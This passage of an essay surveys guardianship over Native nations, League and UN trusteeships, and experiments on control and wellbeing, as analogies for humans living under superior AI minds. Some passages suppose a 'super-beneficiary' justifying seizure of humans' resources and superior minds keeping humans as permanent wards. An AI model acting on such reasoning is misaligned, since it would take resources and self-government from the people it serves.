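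Native nations held about 138 million acres in 1887 and about 48 million in 1934. Roughly 60 million of the lost acres were taken as "surplus", and most of the rest had belonged to individual owners. An amendment of 1906 let the Secretary of the Interior end the trust early for any owner he judged competent. These owners gained control suddenly, with little cash and among neighbours who wanted their land. They had to pay property tax and could sell or mortgage their plots, and many soon lost them to debt, tax sales or fraud. Owners still under the trust had someone else managing their property.

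Carlos Montezuma, a Yavapai doctor who had worked for the Indian Office, the agency that ran the guardianship, thought that the government had created the dependence it claimed to be curing. In *Let My People Go* (1915), he called for abolishing the Office. Becoming citizens did not free Native people from wardship. The Supreme Court held in 1916 that citizens could remain under guardianship, so the guardianship continued after Congress made all Native people born in the country citizens in 1924.

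### What was the guardian's duty worth in court?

In *Seminole Nation v. United States* (1942), the Supreme Court seemed to hold the government to at least as high a standard as a private trustee, who can be sued for losing a beneficiary's money. In the 1870s, officials had paid money owed to individual Seminoles to the tribe's treasurer and creditors, as its council had asked. The tribe later claimed that the council had been corrupt and that the officials knew it. If so, the Court held, the government had not discharged its debt. The Court said the government had taken on "moral obligations of the highest responsibility and trust" and should be judged by "the most exacting fiduciary standards". This is one of the strongest statements of the duty in American law. It fits slightly awkwardly with self-government, because a guardian who meets this standard must sometimes overrule the ward's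 own council.

The government fell far short of that standard in managing allotted land. It leased plots for grazing, logging and oil, and collected rent that it was supposed to credit to the owners. Elouise Cobell, a Blackfeet banker from Montana, sued in 1996 on behalf of several hundred thousand account holders. She first demanded that the government work out how much it had collected and paid out. It could not, because many records had disappeared and ownership had been divided among heirs until hundreds of people might share one plot. The trial judge found cabinet members in contempt, and an appeals court eventually took him off the case because he seemed biased against the Interior Department.

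The parties settled in 2009 for $3.4 billion. About $1.5 billion was for the account holders, and most of the rest was to buy the tiny shares of land from willing owners and return them to tribes. Cobell's lawyers had estimated the loss at tens of billions. Cobell died in 2011, before the payments began. The account holders had much more legal recourse than animals do, but their lawsuit took sixteen years to produce money and depended partly on a 1994 law in which Congress had required proper accounts.

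The government also holds accounts for tribes. The Jicarilla Apache Nation sued over its oil, gas and timber money, saying that the government had kept too much of it in short-term investments and earned too little. It also asked to see the legal advice that officials had received about running the trust. Many American courts would make a private trustee hand this over, because he took the advice on the beneficiary's behalf. In *United States v. Jicarilla Apache Nation* (2011), the Supreme Court refused. It held that the government "acts not as a private trustee" but in its own sovereign interest, and that its duties are only those set by statute. The Court noted that the government may have to weigh the tribe's interests against environmental law or another tribe's claims, and that it paid its own lawyers. This describes a government accurately, and it explains why a government makes a poor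 trustee, since a private trustee who pursued so many competing interests could not keep his position.

*Arizona v. Navajo Nation* (2023), a dispute over water, shows how narrow the duty had become. About 170,000 people live on the Navajo reservation, in a region where 2000 to 2022 were the driest 23 years in more than a century. Under the treaty of 1868, the Navajo promised to make the reservation their permanent home, and the courts accept that a reservation includes the right to the water it needs. The Navajo asked the government to assess how much water they needed and to plan how to supply it. The Supreme Court ruled against them by five votes to four. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, for the majority, held that courts can enforce a duty only if the government has expressly accepted it, and that the treaty contained no promise to secure water. He noted that Congress had authorised billions of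 dollars for Navajo water projects, and he thought any further help was up to Congress and the President.

Gorsuch dissented, joined by the Court's three liberal justices. *U.S. Supreme Court Declines to Expand the Reserved Water Right*, a summary by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, explains that he read the promise of a permanent home as securing some water and obliging the government to manage responsibly what it held for the tribe. According to the Sierra Club's *Supreme Court Rules Against Navajo Nation in Colorado River Case*, he thought the Navajo were making a simple request, for a count of the Colorado River water that the government held in trust for them. His argument seems the stronger one, because a ward who does not know what the guardian holds can hardly tell whether the guardian is neglecting it.

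The majority also held that the government's control over the water did not by itself create a duty, although in *Kagama* the Court had inferred a power from the government's duty to protect the tribes. Anyone who relies on a guardian would want courts to infer duties from the guardian's power instead.

### From approved constitutions to tribal contracts

John Collier, who became commissioner of Indian affairs in 1933, regarded allotment as a disaster. The Indian Reorganization Act of 1934 ended it, extended the remaining trusts indefinitely and invited tribes to adopt constitutions. But the Secretary of the Interior had to approve each constitution, and many also required his approval for important laws. Collier was probably the closest thing to a benevolent guardian that the system produced. He believed, with good reason, that overgrazing was ruining Navajo land, and his officials forced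 Navajo families to give up huge numbers of sheep and goats and shot some of the animals on the spot. For many herders the animals were their savings and much of their way of life. The Navajo voted narrowly against the Act in 1935.

In 1953 Congress announced that it wanted to end Native people's status as wards as fast as possible. Under this policy, which came to be called termination, it withdrew recognition, federal services and land protection from more than a hundred tribes over the following years. The Menominee of Wisconsin lost their hospital, sold lakeside land to pay their taxes, and did not regain recognition until 1973. Montezuma had wanted to end the guardianship, and termination showed how dangerous that could be if the government's obligations ended too. Vine Deloria Jr. (1969), a Standing Rock Sioux writer, attacked both termination and the Bureau of Indian Affairs, the Indian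 Office's successor, in *Custer Died for Your Sins*. He wanted the government to keep its treaty promises and otherwise to sign "a cultural leave-us-alone agreement".

President Nixon endorsed much the same combination in 1970, and Congress put some of it into law in the Indian Self-Determination and Education Assistance Act of 1975. Under the Act, a tribe can ask to take over a federal service, such as a clinic on its reservation, with the money that the agency would have spent on it. Under later amendments, officials must accept within 90 days unless they can show a specific reason to refuse, such as unsatisfactory care or a risk to trust property. If the tribe appeals, the government has to justify the refusal. Once a tribe takes over a service, it hires the staff and manages the work. Under a later version of the scheme, called self-governance, it can also redesign programmes and move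 money between them without asking first. Tribes now run more than half of the federal health system for Native people in this way.

This gives the tribe real power, but Congress still decides the size of the budget it manages, the United States remains the trustee, and officials can take a programme back if it endangers people or trust property. The tribe's authority over the clinic comes from a contract under a federal statute, which Congress could repeal. Its authority to govern its own members is older than the United States, but under *Lone Wolf* Congress can override that too.

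Presidents can also reverse policy toward tribes. In December 2023 President Biden issued an order to make federal money for tribes more flexible and easier to get, and President Trump revoked it in March 2025. That November the Supreme Court declined to reconsider *Kagama* in the case of Quentin Veneno, a Jicarilla Apache man convicted in federal court of assaulting another member of his tribe. Gorsuch (2025), joined only by Justice Clarence Thomas, wrote in *Quentin Veneno, Jr. v. United States* that the theory of plenary power "should make this Court blush". He argued that it rests on old prejudices and has no basis in the Constitution, and that tribes wanting federal help with serious crimes can agree to it by treaty. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *After Nearly One Year, SCOTUS Denies Cert In Vehicle To Overrule Kagama* (2025), the Court had rescheduled the case seventeen times,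 apparently while Gorsuch looked for votes.

The two probably want different things. Turtle Talk, a blog on Indian law, suggests that Thomas would limit tribal sovereignty as well as the power of Congress. Congress has used its broad power both to protect tribes and to break them up, so a ruling that cut that power back carelessly might also weaken the 1975 Act or the laws that keep Native children in Native families. SCOTUSblog's *Conservative justices question the foundation of U.S. colonial rule* points out that Congress could still, in principle, dissolve a tribe for no reason. Law360's *Justices Uphold 10th Circ. Native American Assault Rulings* reports that by June 2026 the Supreme Court had left in place two rulings that the Major Crimes Act does not allow convictions for simple assault. Those rulings limit what federal prosecutors can do under the Major Crimes Act, but Congress can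 still rewrite it.

### Conquest, land and a false claim of superiority

Some of this history has no parallel in the proposals for a human floor. The United States acquired its wards through war, forced removal and treaties signed under pressure, then cited their weakness as its reason for governing them. Humans might instead agree to a floor in advance, while they still had something to bargain with, as Shulman and Bostrom's compromise assumes. But some Native nations had bargaining power too. According to Marshall's opinion in *Worcester*, the Americans were at least as anxious for peace as the Cherokee when the two signed their first treaty in 1785. Less than half a century later, the balance of power had shifted and the United States did not keep its promises.

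The United States was the guardian of Native nations, but it also wanted their land. A superior mind might not want human farms or cities, which would give it less reason to cheat its wards. But settlers justified taking "surplus" land by arguing that Native people had more than they could use and that others would use it better. A super-beneficiary, a being that gains far more well-being from resources than humans do, could make the same argument for taking humans' share, and unlike the settlers, it might be right that it would use the resources better.

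The most important difference between Native nations and humans living under superior minds is in ability. In 1913 the Supreme Court justified federal control over the Pueblo peoples of New Mexico, who had governed their own towns for centuries, by calling them "simple, uninformed and inferior". This was false. People living under minds that really were wiser could truthfully say, as the Cherokee had in 1831, that they were able to run their own affairs, but they could not deny that their guardian would often run them better.

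## How did international trusteeship work, and why was it abandoned?

Spaniards claimed that the peoples of the Americas would do better under Spanish rule long before American judges relied on the same kind of claim. In January 1539 Francisco de Vitoria, a Dominican friar who taught theology at Salamanca, lectured on whether anything could justify that rule. *The First Relectio*, the text of his lecture, first considers the argument that the Indians were natural slaves, too dull to own anything. Vitoria replied that they obviously had the use of reason, because they had magistrates, laws, marriage, workshops and trade. He added that even a small child can own property, because a child can be wronged and so has rights, and that an orphan's inheritance does not become the guardian's. But he thought animals had no rights, because a man who drives a wolf from its prey does it no injustice.

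This protected the Indians' property but did not settle who should govern them. Vitoria considered an argument for Spanish rule that he would neither affirm nor entirely condemn. Some Spaniards reported that the Indians were unfit to run a proper state. If that were true of all of them, he thought, the Spanish monarchs would have a duty to govern them, just as they would have a duty to take charge of a country where every adult had died and only children were left. They could govern the children only until they grew up. Their rule over the Indians would also have to be for the Indians' benefit and not merely for Spanish profit, and he saw "all the danger to soul and salvation" in this condition.

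Vitoria did not explain who would judge whether a people was incapable of governing itself, or whether foreign rule benefited it. In 1539 the judges would have been Spaniards. The plenary power that American courts later gave Congress over Native nations also left the judgment to the guardian. In the twentieth century, governments tried giving part of it to international bodies.

### A sacred trust

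After the First World War, the victors held Germany's colonies and much of the Ottoman Empire. They agreed to govern these territories as "mandatories" on behalf of the new League of Nations instead of annexing them outright. *Article 22 of the Covenant of the League of Nations* described the well-being and development of peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves" in the modern world as "a sacred trust of civilization", and said "advanced nations" would act as their tutors. The article set out three grades of mandate, soon known as A, B and C.

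| Class | Main territories | The mandatory's power | Prospect of independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Iraq, Syria, Lebanon, Palestine | In theory, to give advice and assistance | Provisional recognition until they could stand alone |
| B | Tanganyika, Ruanda-Urundi, Togoland, the Cameroons | To govern, while banning the slave trade and the traffic in arms and liquor | None stated |
| C | South West Africa, New Guinea, Samoa, Nauru, Micronesia | To govern under its own laws, as part of its own territory | None stated |

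Each mandatory power sent the League of Nations an annual report, which a Permanent Mandates Commission of experts examined. From 1923 inhabitants could also send petitions, but only through the government they were complaining about, which could add its comments. The Commission did not visit the territories or hear petitioners in person, and it could only advise.

The League's promises were fairly easy to break. Under Article 22, the wishes of the former Ottoman communities had to be "a principal consideration" in choosing their mandatory. An American commission reported in 1919 that very few Syrians wanted France, but France got Syria anyway and took Damascus by force in 1920. In 1922 South Africa, the mandatory for South West Africa, sent aircraft to bomb the Bondelswarts, a Nama people who had revolted partly over a heavy dog tax, and killed about a hundred of them. The League's Mandates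 Commission criticised South Africa but the country kept its mandate. According to the United Nations' *The Trust Territory of the Pacific Islands (Micronesia)* (1993), Japan developed Micronesia mainly for Japanese settlers, who made up about 58 per cent of the population by 1938.

Ending a mandate could also be dangerous. In 1932 the League admitted Iraq as an independent state on Britain's assurance that it was ready, although some of its Assyrian Christian minority had petitioned for protection. In August 1933 the Iraqi army massacred Assyrian villagers. Britain had kept its air bases in Iraq by treaty, and because it wanted a cheaper arrangement, Iraq probably looked readier than it was.

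### What the United Nations added

The founders of the United Nations kept the phrase "sacred trust" and applied it to every colony. In Article 73 of the Charter (*Chapter XI*), members accepted that the interests of a colony's inhabitants were "paramount" and promised to develop self-government there. For most colonies, though, the only outside review was of statistics that the ruling state sent to New York "for information purposes".

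Article 76, in Chapter XII of the UN Charter, made "progressive development towards self-government or independence" a goal for trust territories, according to each territory's circumstances and the freely expressed wishes of its people. Article 22 of the League Covenant had set no such goal for the B and C mandates. Under Chapter XIII, a new Trusteeship Council could accept petitions, send visiting missions at times agreed with the governing state, and question that state about its progress. Half the Council's members were states that governed trust territories, and half were states that did not. These members were governments with interests of their own, whereas the League's commission had consisted of independent experts.

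Of the eleven territories that entered the system, ten were former mandates. The eleventh was Italian Somaliland, which Italy had lost in the war and regained in 1950 as trustee, with a ten-year deadline for independence. This deadline did not depend on anyone certifying that the Somalis were ready. The territory became independent on time, in July 1960, and merged with the former British Somaliland to form Somalia.

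Tanganyika, which Britain governed, had no such date. A visiting mission suggested in 1954 that the territory could govern itself within 20 to 25 years, and Britain objected to any timetable. In 1955 Julius Nyerere, who led the main nationalist party, made the case for independence to the Trusteeship Council, and Tanganyika became independent in 1961. It is hard to tell how much the Council hastened this, because Britain was also giving up colonies that the Council did not supervise.

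The Trusteeship Council was least useful to the Marshall Islanders. Their islands were part of the Trust Territory of the Pacific Islands, which the United States governed as a "strategic area". This status let it build bases and close off islands, and gave the Security Council, where the United States had a veto, the final say over the trusteeship's terms. Between 1946 and 1958 the United States tested nuclear weapons at Bikini and Enewetak, after removing the inhabitants against their will. In 1954 fallout from a hydrogen bomb reached people on other atolls. According to *Islanders' Petition On H-Bomb*, a newspaper report from that June, the islanders complained to the Trusteeship Council of burns, nausea, low blood counts and hair loss.

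The United States did not object to a discussion. The Soviet delegate proposed telling the United States to stop the tests, and the Indian delegate proposed suspending them until the International Court of Justice had given an opinion on their legality, according to a British minister's statement to Parliament recorded in Hansard (1954). The Council instead voted nine to three that the tests should continue if the United States considered them necessary for world peace and security, the New Zealand newspaper Press reported in *U.N. Approves U.S. Tests* (1954). The petition had gone through the proper procedure, but the vote left the decision to the United States as guardian. American officials suspended Dwight Heine, a Marshallese petitioner, from his post after he brought a second petition in 1956.

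### How long it took Palau to leave

Palau, an island group of about 15,000 people in the same territory, was the last to leave the trusteeship. Its voters wanted free association with the United States, under which Palau would govern itself and receive American money while the United States controlled its defence. But Palau's constitution restricted nuclear weapons, and setting those restrictions aside required a 75 per cent vote. The United Nations paper lists seven referendums from 1983 to 1990, in which between 60 and 73 per cent voted for the agreement. The highest vote came in August 1987, after an amendment had apparently lowered the threshold to a simple majority. Opponents challenged the amendment in court, violence broke out, and in 1988 Palau's Supreme Court ruled the amendment invalid.

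In 1991 Palau asked the United States to separate the nuclear terms from the rest of the agreement, reconsider how much land its armed forces needed, and shorten the agreement from 50 years to 15. The United States replied that the terms could not change. It added that Palau was free to choose, even full independence, but more than $400 million in aid depended on accepting the agreement. In November 1992 voters lowered the threshold for approving the agreement. A year later, according to *Palau Compact implementation urged*, 68 per cent chose free association, slightly less than in some of the earlier votes that had failed. Palau became independent in October 1994, and the Trusteeship Council suspended its work a month later.

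The United Nations' *Trusteeship Council* page calls the system a success because every trust territory has become self-governing or independent, some by joining a neighbour. That is true, and a far better record than the reservations'. But Palau had to negotiate its release with its guardian, the United States, which wanted military rights there and could wait for them.

### Who could sue for South West Africa?

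South Africa never put its mandate under the trusteeship system. In 1946 it asked to annex South West Africa, claiming that most of the black population had agreed through their chiefs, but the General Assembly refused. Herero leaders had told the United Nations that they did not want annexation, and when South Africa stopped them from travelling, a British priest, Michael Scott, spoke for them in New York. *South West Africa And The International Court* (2023) describes how South Africa then took the position that its mandate had lapsed with the League and that it had no obligation to make a new agreement with the United Nations.

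The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for advice. In *South-West Africa Cases; Advisory Opinion Concerning the International Status* (1950), the judges held unanimously that the territory was still under the mandate. By twelve votes to two, they held that South Africa must keep sending reports and petitions and that the United Nations should now supervise the mandate. A smaller majority held that South Africa did not have to place the territory under trusteeship. The opinion was not binding, and South Africa ignored it.

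Ethiopia and Liberia, both former League members, then brought a case whose result would bind South Africa. The mandate required South Africa to "promote to the utmost" the inhabitants' well-being and social progress, and let any League member take a dispute about its terms to court. Ethiopia and Liberia argued that apartheid, South Africa's system of racial separation and white rule, broke that duty. In 1962 the judges voted eight to seven to hear the case. In July 1966, after years of argument about how people in the territory lived, they split seven to seven, and the president used his casting vote to break the tie. The court ruled that Ethiopia and Liberia had no legal right or interest in how South Africa treated the inhabitants, because South Africa had owed its duty to promote their well-being to the League as a body.

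The League no longer existed, and only states could bring such a case, which ruled out both the United Nations and the inhabitants. The Court had ruled only that nobody before it was entitled to ask whether South Africa was treating the inhabitants properly. The records of AALCO, a legal body of Asian and African governments, include a Pakistani delegate's complaint that judges had dismissed a case about self-determination "on a technical ground". His anger is understandable, but the ruling reflected a real difficulty, because the drafters of the mandate had given South Africa duties without clearly giving anyone else the power to enforce them.

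South Africa's strongest argument was that it had never agreed to this supervisor. According to AALCO's summary of his opinion, Judge van Wyk, whom South Africa had appointed to the Court for the case, pointed out that the Charter provided nothing like the League's commission of experts. That is a fair point about who should supervise, but South Africa was refusing supervision by anyone.

In October 1966 the General Assembly declared the mandate over. In 1971 the Court advised, by thirteen votes to two, that South Africa's presence was illegal and that it had to leave, and by eleven votes to four that other states must not treat its rule as lawful. The rulings helped to isolate South Africa but could not force it out, and it stayed for nearly twenty more years while fighting a guerrilla war with the independence movement. In 1988 it agreed to leave, in a deal that also took Cuban troops out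 of Angola. Namibia, as the territory had become known, gained independence in 1990, after an election that the United Nations supervised.

### When readiness stopped counting

By the time the judges split, most governments had given up the idea behind trusteeship. In December 1960 the General Assembly passed Resolution 1514, the Declaration on the Granting of Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples, by 89 votes to none, with nine abstentions, including Britain, France, Belgium, Portugal, South Africa and the United States. The resolution called for immediate steps to transfer power to all dependent peoples, without conditions. Its third paragraph rejected the trustees' usual excuse, stating that a lack of political, economic, social or educational preparedness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence".

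The history of colonial rule had made it hard to believe the excuse that a ward was not ready for independence. The trustee judged whether the ward was ready, often gained from deciding that it was not, and ran the schools that could have prepared it. In 1955 a Belgian academic, A. A. J. van Bilsen, caused a scandal by suggesting that Belgium prepare the Congo for independence over thirty years. The Congo became independent in 1960 with fewer than thirty African university graduates in a country of about fourteen million, and its army mutinied within days.

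Defenders of trusteeship could say that the Congo showed how much preparation matters, and critics could answer that Belgium had produced only thirty graduates in half a century of rule. I think both are right, and that together these points show why a test of readiness fails when the party applying it also controls whether anyone can pass.

In *Between Anarchy and Society* (2003), the political theorist William Bain traces how trusteeship lost its legitimacy. He argues that it made sense only to people who saw the world as a hierarchy, in which politically mature nations owed help to the rest. Decolonisation replaced that hierarchy with the legal equality of states. Independence became a right of every people rather than something some had yet to earn, so a trustee's offer to prepare a people for it became an insult, even if the trustee had kept all its promises.

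Bain's account explains why trusteeship was abandoned rather than reformed, though it probably overstates the role of ideas. The empires were also short of money after the war, their subjects were increasingly willing to fight them, and both superpowers, at least in public, wanted the empires to end.

### The case for bringing it back

Some of the new states then collapsed. *Saving Failed States*, an article published in the winter of 1992–93 by the former American diplomat Gerald Helman and the lawyer Steven Ratner, compared such countries to people who can no longer manage their affairs and proposed that the United Nations act as their conservator. A formal return to trusteeship would have required amending the UN Charter, since Article 78 rules it out for member states. There was still a strong argument for something similar. People in a country run by militias do not govern themselves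 anyway, so an outside administration might take nothing from them and could give them courts and elections.

The political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin noted in *Neotrusteeship and the Problem of Weak States* (2004) that, unlike colonial powers, the new trustees are mostly coalitions that want to leave as soon as they can. Their wards therefore have more reason to fear neglect than permanent rule.

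The two best-known attempts had very different results. After East Timor voted to leave Indonesia in 1999, the United Nations governed it with full legislative and executive power, to the annoyance of many Timorese leaders, and handed over power in May 2002. In Bosnia, a foreign official called the High Representative gained the power in 1997 to impose laws and dismiss elected politicians. In a single day in 2004 he removed about sixty officials, who had no right of appeal. In 2008 the governments overseeing his office listed the objectives and conditions that Bosnia must meet before the office could close, and it was still open in 2025. Its defenders can reasonably say that the peace has held. But supervision that depended on a test of readiness again lasted much longer than it would have with a fixed end date, partly because Bosnian politicians could leave the hard decisions to the High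 Representative.

### A promise to end

Unlike animal welfare law, trusteeship came with a promise that it would end, and part of the guardian's job was to prepare its wards to manage without it. The Animal Welfare Act has no procedure for animals to take over their own affairs, because Parliament did not expect them to. But Vitoria's orphans would grow up, and Article 22 described its peoples as "not yet" able to stand alone. Even John Stuart Mill, who defended despotism over people he called barbarians, made their improvement a condition.

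The value of a promise to end trusteeship once humans are ready would depend on what counted as ready. If the test were Vitoria's evidence of laws, magistrates and trade, humans would already pass, and there would be no reason to begin a trusteeship. The League's standard was the ability to cope with the conditions of the modern world, which the strongest parties largely create. Superior minds could make law, finance and war harder to follow every year without meaning any harm. Humans might then learn more in each generation and still fall further short of the standard, so the trusteeship would never end even though the guardian had kept its promise.

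Some people might eventually match the guardian through posthuman development, an option Bostrom and Shulman include in their "fantastically good life." This is a little like the American policy of releasing Native landowners from trust one at a time, as an official judged each of them competent. Posthuman development would not help people who wanted to govern themselves while remaining human.

A fixed date for independence, like Somaliland's, would still work if the ward never caught up with its guardian, and so would the rule in Resolution 1514, because neither depends on the ward's ability. But people who voted for the resolution could also say, correctly, that colonised peoples were not less able by nature, and humans could not say this to a superior mind. They would have to argue that a less able people may govern itself anyway. Vitoria's orphans show that this is not always true, since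 a country of five-year-olds would need a guardian for as long as its people stayed five. Adult humans, however, can already run a society, and the arrival of a much cleverer neighbour would not take that ability away.

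## Do people and animals fare worse when they are cared for but have no control?

Adult humans can run a society, but that doesn't show that running it is good for them. Reservation agents and trustees claimed that their wards would be healthier and richer under supervision. When the wards did badly, the cause could have been the lack of control, or lost land, bad food or radioactive fallout. A clean test would give two groups the same food, shelter and company but let only one make decisions. Experimenters have come fairly close to this with old people and closer with animals. Nobody can do it with nations, so the evidence is weakest on self-government, the kind of control that matters most for a floor.

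### A speech and a houseplant

The best-known experiment took place in a Connecticut nursing home. In *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976), the psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin suggested that much of the frailty of people in institutions came from having almost no decisions to make, and so might be reversible. The home's administrator gave a different talk on each of two floors. On one floor, the administrator told residents that they were responsible for themselves. *Flipping Patients and Frames* recounts that they could decide how to arrange their furniture, and each could have a plant to look after. On the other floor, the administrator stressed how much the staff would do for the residents. They also got plants, but the nurses watered them.

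Three weeks later, nurses judged that 93 per cent of the residents given more responsibility had improved and that 71 per cent of the others had declined. The residents' own answers showed a smaller difference. According to the World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, average happiness rose from 6.31 to 6.65 on the floor with more responsibility and fell from 5.99 to 5.84 on the other. Only 45 people answered, about half of those eligible.

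The experimenters had chosen two floors with similar residents and randomly assigned each floor one of the two talks. This kept neighbours from discussing the different talks, but it means the study compared two floors rather than 91 people. Hall points out in *Hotels and houseplants* that one floor might have had more sunshine, fitter residents or kinder staff. The residents also got a speech, some choices and a plant all at once, so nobody can say which of these helped.

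The experiment became famous for its eighteen-month follow-up, when Rodin and Langer found that 7 of the 47 residents in the first group had died, against 13 of the 44 in the second. They reported this difference as highly significant, but they had made an arithmetical mistake. Their corrected figure put the probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance at about 8 per cent, above the usual 5 per cent threshold. The psychologist Green (2014) ran a more standard test on the same deaths and also found no significant difference.

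Hall's conclusion that there was no true effect on mortality is also too strong. A simple calculation from the death counts gives a plausible range from about 2 more deaths per hundred residents to about 31 fewer. An experiment this small could easily miss a real benefit, and it could also show a large one by chance. Hall counts more than 900 citations of the follow-up and perhaps three of the correction.

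Later research has not settled the matter. *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence* compared the two messages again, with 14 residents in each group, which is enough to detect only a very large effect. Andresen and Puggaard (2008), in *Autonomy among physically frail older people in nursing home settings*, wrote that there were no studies of whether activities based on frail residents' own wishes could increase their sense of autonomy. Better designs are possible. Roos, Silén and colleagues (2016), in *An intervention targeting fundamental values among caregivers at residential facilities*, randomised units across twelve Swedish facilities, but they trained the caregivers rather than giving residents decisions to make.

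*The distinctiveness of human aging II*, a recent review, describes American homes that let residents decide when to get up and have breakfast, and reports a drop in adverse health events after one such reorganisation. This is encouraging, though a home that changes its routine usually changes its layout, staffing and mood as well. The review also says that Langer and Rodin "demonstrated" the health benefits of discretion, which is too strong, especially since Langer's later work on mind and body has drawn similar criticism. Brown and Gelman (2026), in *This is the reason for external replication*, argue that the claims in that later work need independent replication before anyone treats them as established.

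### When the visits stopped

Richard Schulz's 1976 experiment was better designed and had a more awkward result. He assigned 40 residents of a retirement home to four groups of ten, and students visited three of the groups for two months. Residents in the first group chose when the visits happened and how long they lasted. Those in the second group got the same pattern of visits and knew when to expect them, but had no choice. Students visited the third group unannounced, and the fourth group had no visitors.

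The residents who chose their visits and those who only knew the timetable ended up healthier, more active and more hopeful than the others. But the first group did no better than the second. At least over two months, a reliable guardian could apparently provide the full benefit of choice by telling people what was going to happen to them.

Schulz and Barbara Hanusa checked on the residents two, two and a half and three and a half years later. The two groups that had gained from the visits had declined sharply once the study ended, while the other two had stayed fairly stable. Each group started with ten people, so a few illnesses could have produced much of this pattern. The decline is still a warning to anyone who plans to give wards some control as an experiment. Langer and Rodin's residents kept their responsibilities after the researchers left, whereas Schulz's lost the visits and everything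 that came with them.

### Monkeys with levers

Animal experimenters can match the care more exactly with a method called yoking. One animal has a working lever, and its partner receives whatever the first animal gets, at the same moment, regardless of what the partner does. Any difference between them should then come from having or lacking control.

In 1976 Hanson, Larson and Snowdon played loud noise to rhesus monkeys and measured cortisol, a hormone that rises under stress. Monkeys that could stop the noise with a lever had about the same cortisol as monkeys that heard no noise. Monkeys without control had much higher levels, and so did monkeys whose lever had stopped working. Losing control seems to have been roughly as stressful as never having had it.

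A good guardian would turn off unpleasant noise, so an experiment on control over good things is more relevant to a floor. Mineka, Gunnar and Champoux (1986) raised infant monkeys in small groups of peers. Some groups could work levers and chains to get food, water and treats, while yoked groups got the same supplies with no control over them. Both were well fed. In tests later in their first year, the monkeys with control got used to a frightening toy sooner and explored an unfamiliar playroom more. Because the infants grew up in groups, there were far fewer independent cases than monkeys. Still, the finding fits Langer and Rodin's better than Schulz's, because the same goods did more for animals that had obtained them for themselves. Buchanan-Smith and Badihi (2012) also reported signs of better welfare in marmosets that could switch on an extra light.

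Control can also be a burden. In 1958 Joseph Brady described "executive monkeys", which had to keep pressing a lever to prevent electric shocks to themselves and a partner. The executives developed ulcers and their partners did not. But Brady had chosen the monkeys that pressed fastest as executives, so he may have selected the most anxious ones. When Jay Weiss assigned rats at random around 1970, the rats with control developed fewer ulcers than their helpless partners. He then changed the task so that each attempt to escape also brought a brief shock, and the rats with control did worse.

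In 1964 the psychologist Russell Church argued that yoking has a flaw. The animal with the lever presses it when the noise bothers it, so its partner gets quiet at times that suit the first animal. Some of the apparent benefit of control may therefore come from getting what one wants when one wants it. A guardian who knew exactly what each ward wanted could provide that part of the benefit without giving the ward control.

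Marek Špinka's review, *Animal agency, animal awareness and animal welfare* (2019), gives a reason to think that fit is not all that matters. He distinguishes several levels of agency. An animal may act to get what it wants now, or explore and play to build skills for later, and some animals may pursue long-term aims. An animal that receives food exactly when it needs it misses the chance to learn how to find it. Mineka's results are consistent with this, since her monkeys' advantage appeared in situations that were new to them.

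In 1967 Seligman and Maier found that most dogs that had received inescapable shocks later failed to escape from shocks they could have avoided, while dogs that had been able to stop the earlier shocks did not have this trouble. They called this learned helplessness, because the dogs seemed to have learned that nothing they did mattered. In 2016 they reversed this explanation, based on later research on rats' brains. They concluded that passivity is the default response to prolonged distress, and that animals learn that they have control. If that holds for people, a ward who had grown up in perfect comfort might never have learned to cope without the guardian.

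### Native nations that make their own decisions

A monkey with a lever controls its own supplies, but it has no part in making rules with others. The best evidence on the effects of shared rule-making comes from Native nations in the United States, because their degree of self-government has varied from one reservation to the next. The boldest claim comes from Stephen Cornell and Joseph Kalt, who founded a Harvard research project on tribal development in the 1980s. After studying many nations, they wrote that they could not find a single case of sustained economic success in which outsiders made the major decisions. They argue that a nation also needs capable institutions of its own, such as courts free from political interference, and that these institutions must match its people's ideas about legitimate authority.

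Cornell and Kalt worked largely from case studies, which leave the direction of cause uncertain. Nations with able leaders may be the ones that take over federal programmes, and they might have prospered anyway. Prosperity can also lead to self-government, because a richer nation can hire the lawyers, accountants and staff it needs. Krepps and Caves (1994) provide somewhat stronger evidence from tribal forests, where tribes had used the 1975 Self-Determination Act to take over varying amounts of forestry work from the Bureau of Indian Affairs. They found that the more work a tribe did itself, the more timber each worker produced and the better the price. They attributed this to incentives, since a tribe loses money when its foresters do badly, while a federal official keeps his salary.

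Some evidence suggests that having less control can leave people better off. In 1953 Congress gave certain states jurisdiction over the reservations inside their borders, which reduced the tribes' own authority. Anderson and Parker (2008) found that incomes grew about 30 per cent more between 1969 and 1999 on reservations under state courts than on those under tribal courts. They think outsiders were more willing to lend and invest when the tribe did not control the court that would hear disputes. Other researchers have blamed the same law for more crime. Anderson and Parker's result suggests that a people can gain by limiting its own power, though it would normally want to choose the limits itself.

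The economist Christian Dippel studied reservations where the government had combined bands that used to govern themselves separately, which he called forced coexistence. The government did this more often where miners wanted the land. That demand had little to do with how well the bands would later get on, so Dippel could use it to separate the effect of combining the bands from the effect of their character. In a 2014 paper, he found that incomes in 2000 were about 30 per cent lower on reservations with forced coexistence. Much of the gap opened only after the 1980s, as tribal governments gained more authority and the factions had more to fight over. The federal government had made these combinations, and the bands would presumably have chosen different partners. This weakens any defence of guardianship on the grounds that federal control had been keeping the peace.

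Akee, Jorgensen and Sunde (2015) compared American Indian nations that already had constitutions. Those whose council chose the chief executive did better economically over the long run than those whose voters elected a president directly. To account for the possibility that richer nations simply prefer one form, the researchers used the circumstances in which each nation adopted its constitution. Because they compared two forms of self-government, their study provides little evidence about whether self-government is better than none. It implies, though, that a guarantee of self-government could do much less good if the guardian also wrote the constitution.

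### Suicide in British Columbia

Michael Chandler and Christopher Lalonde (1998) studied suicides in nearly 200 First Nations communities in British Columbia between 1987 and 1992. They counted how many of six markers each community had: a claim to its traditional land, a degree of self-government, a building for cultural activities, and control of its schools, its health services, and its police and fire services. Communities with none of these had a youth suicide rate of about 137 per 100,000 a year, while those with all six had no youth suicides. Self-government was associated with the largest difference of any single marker, with a rate of about 18 per 100,000 in communities that had it and 121 in those that did not. Data for the rest of the 1990s showed a similar pattern.

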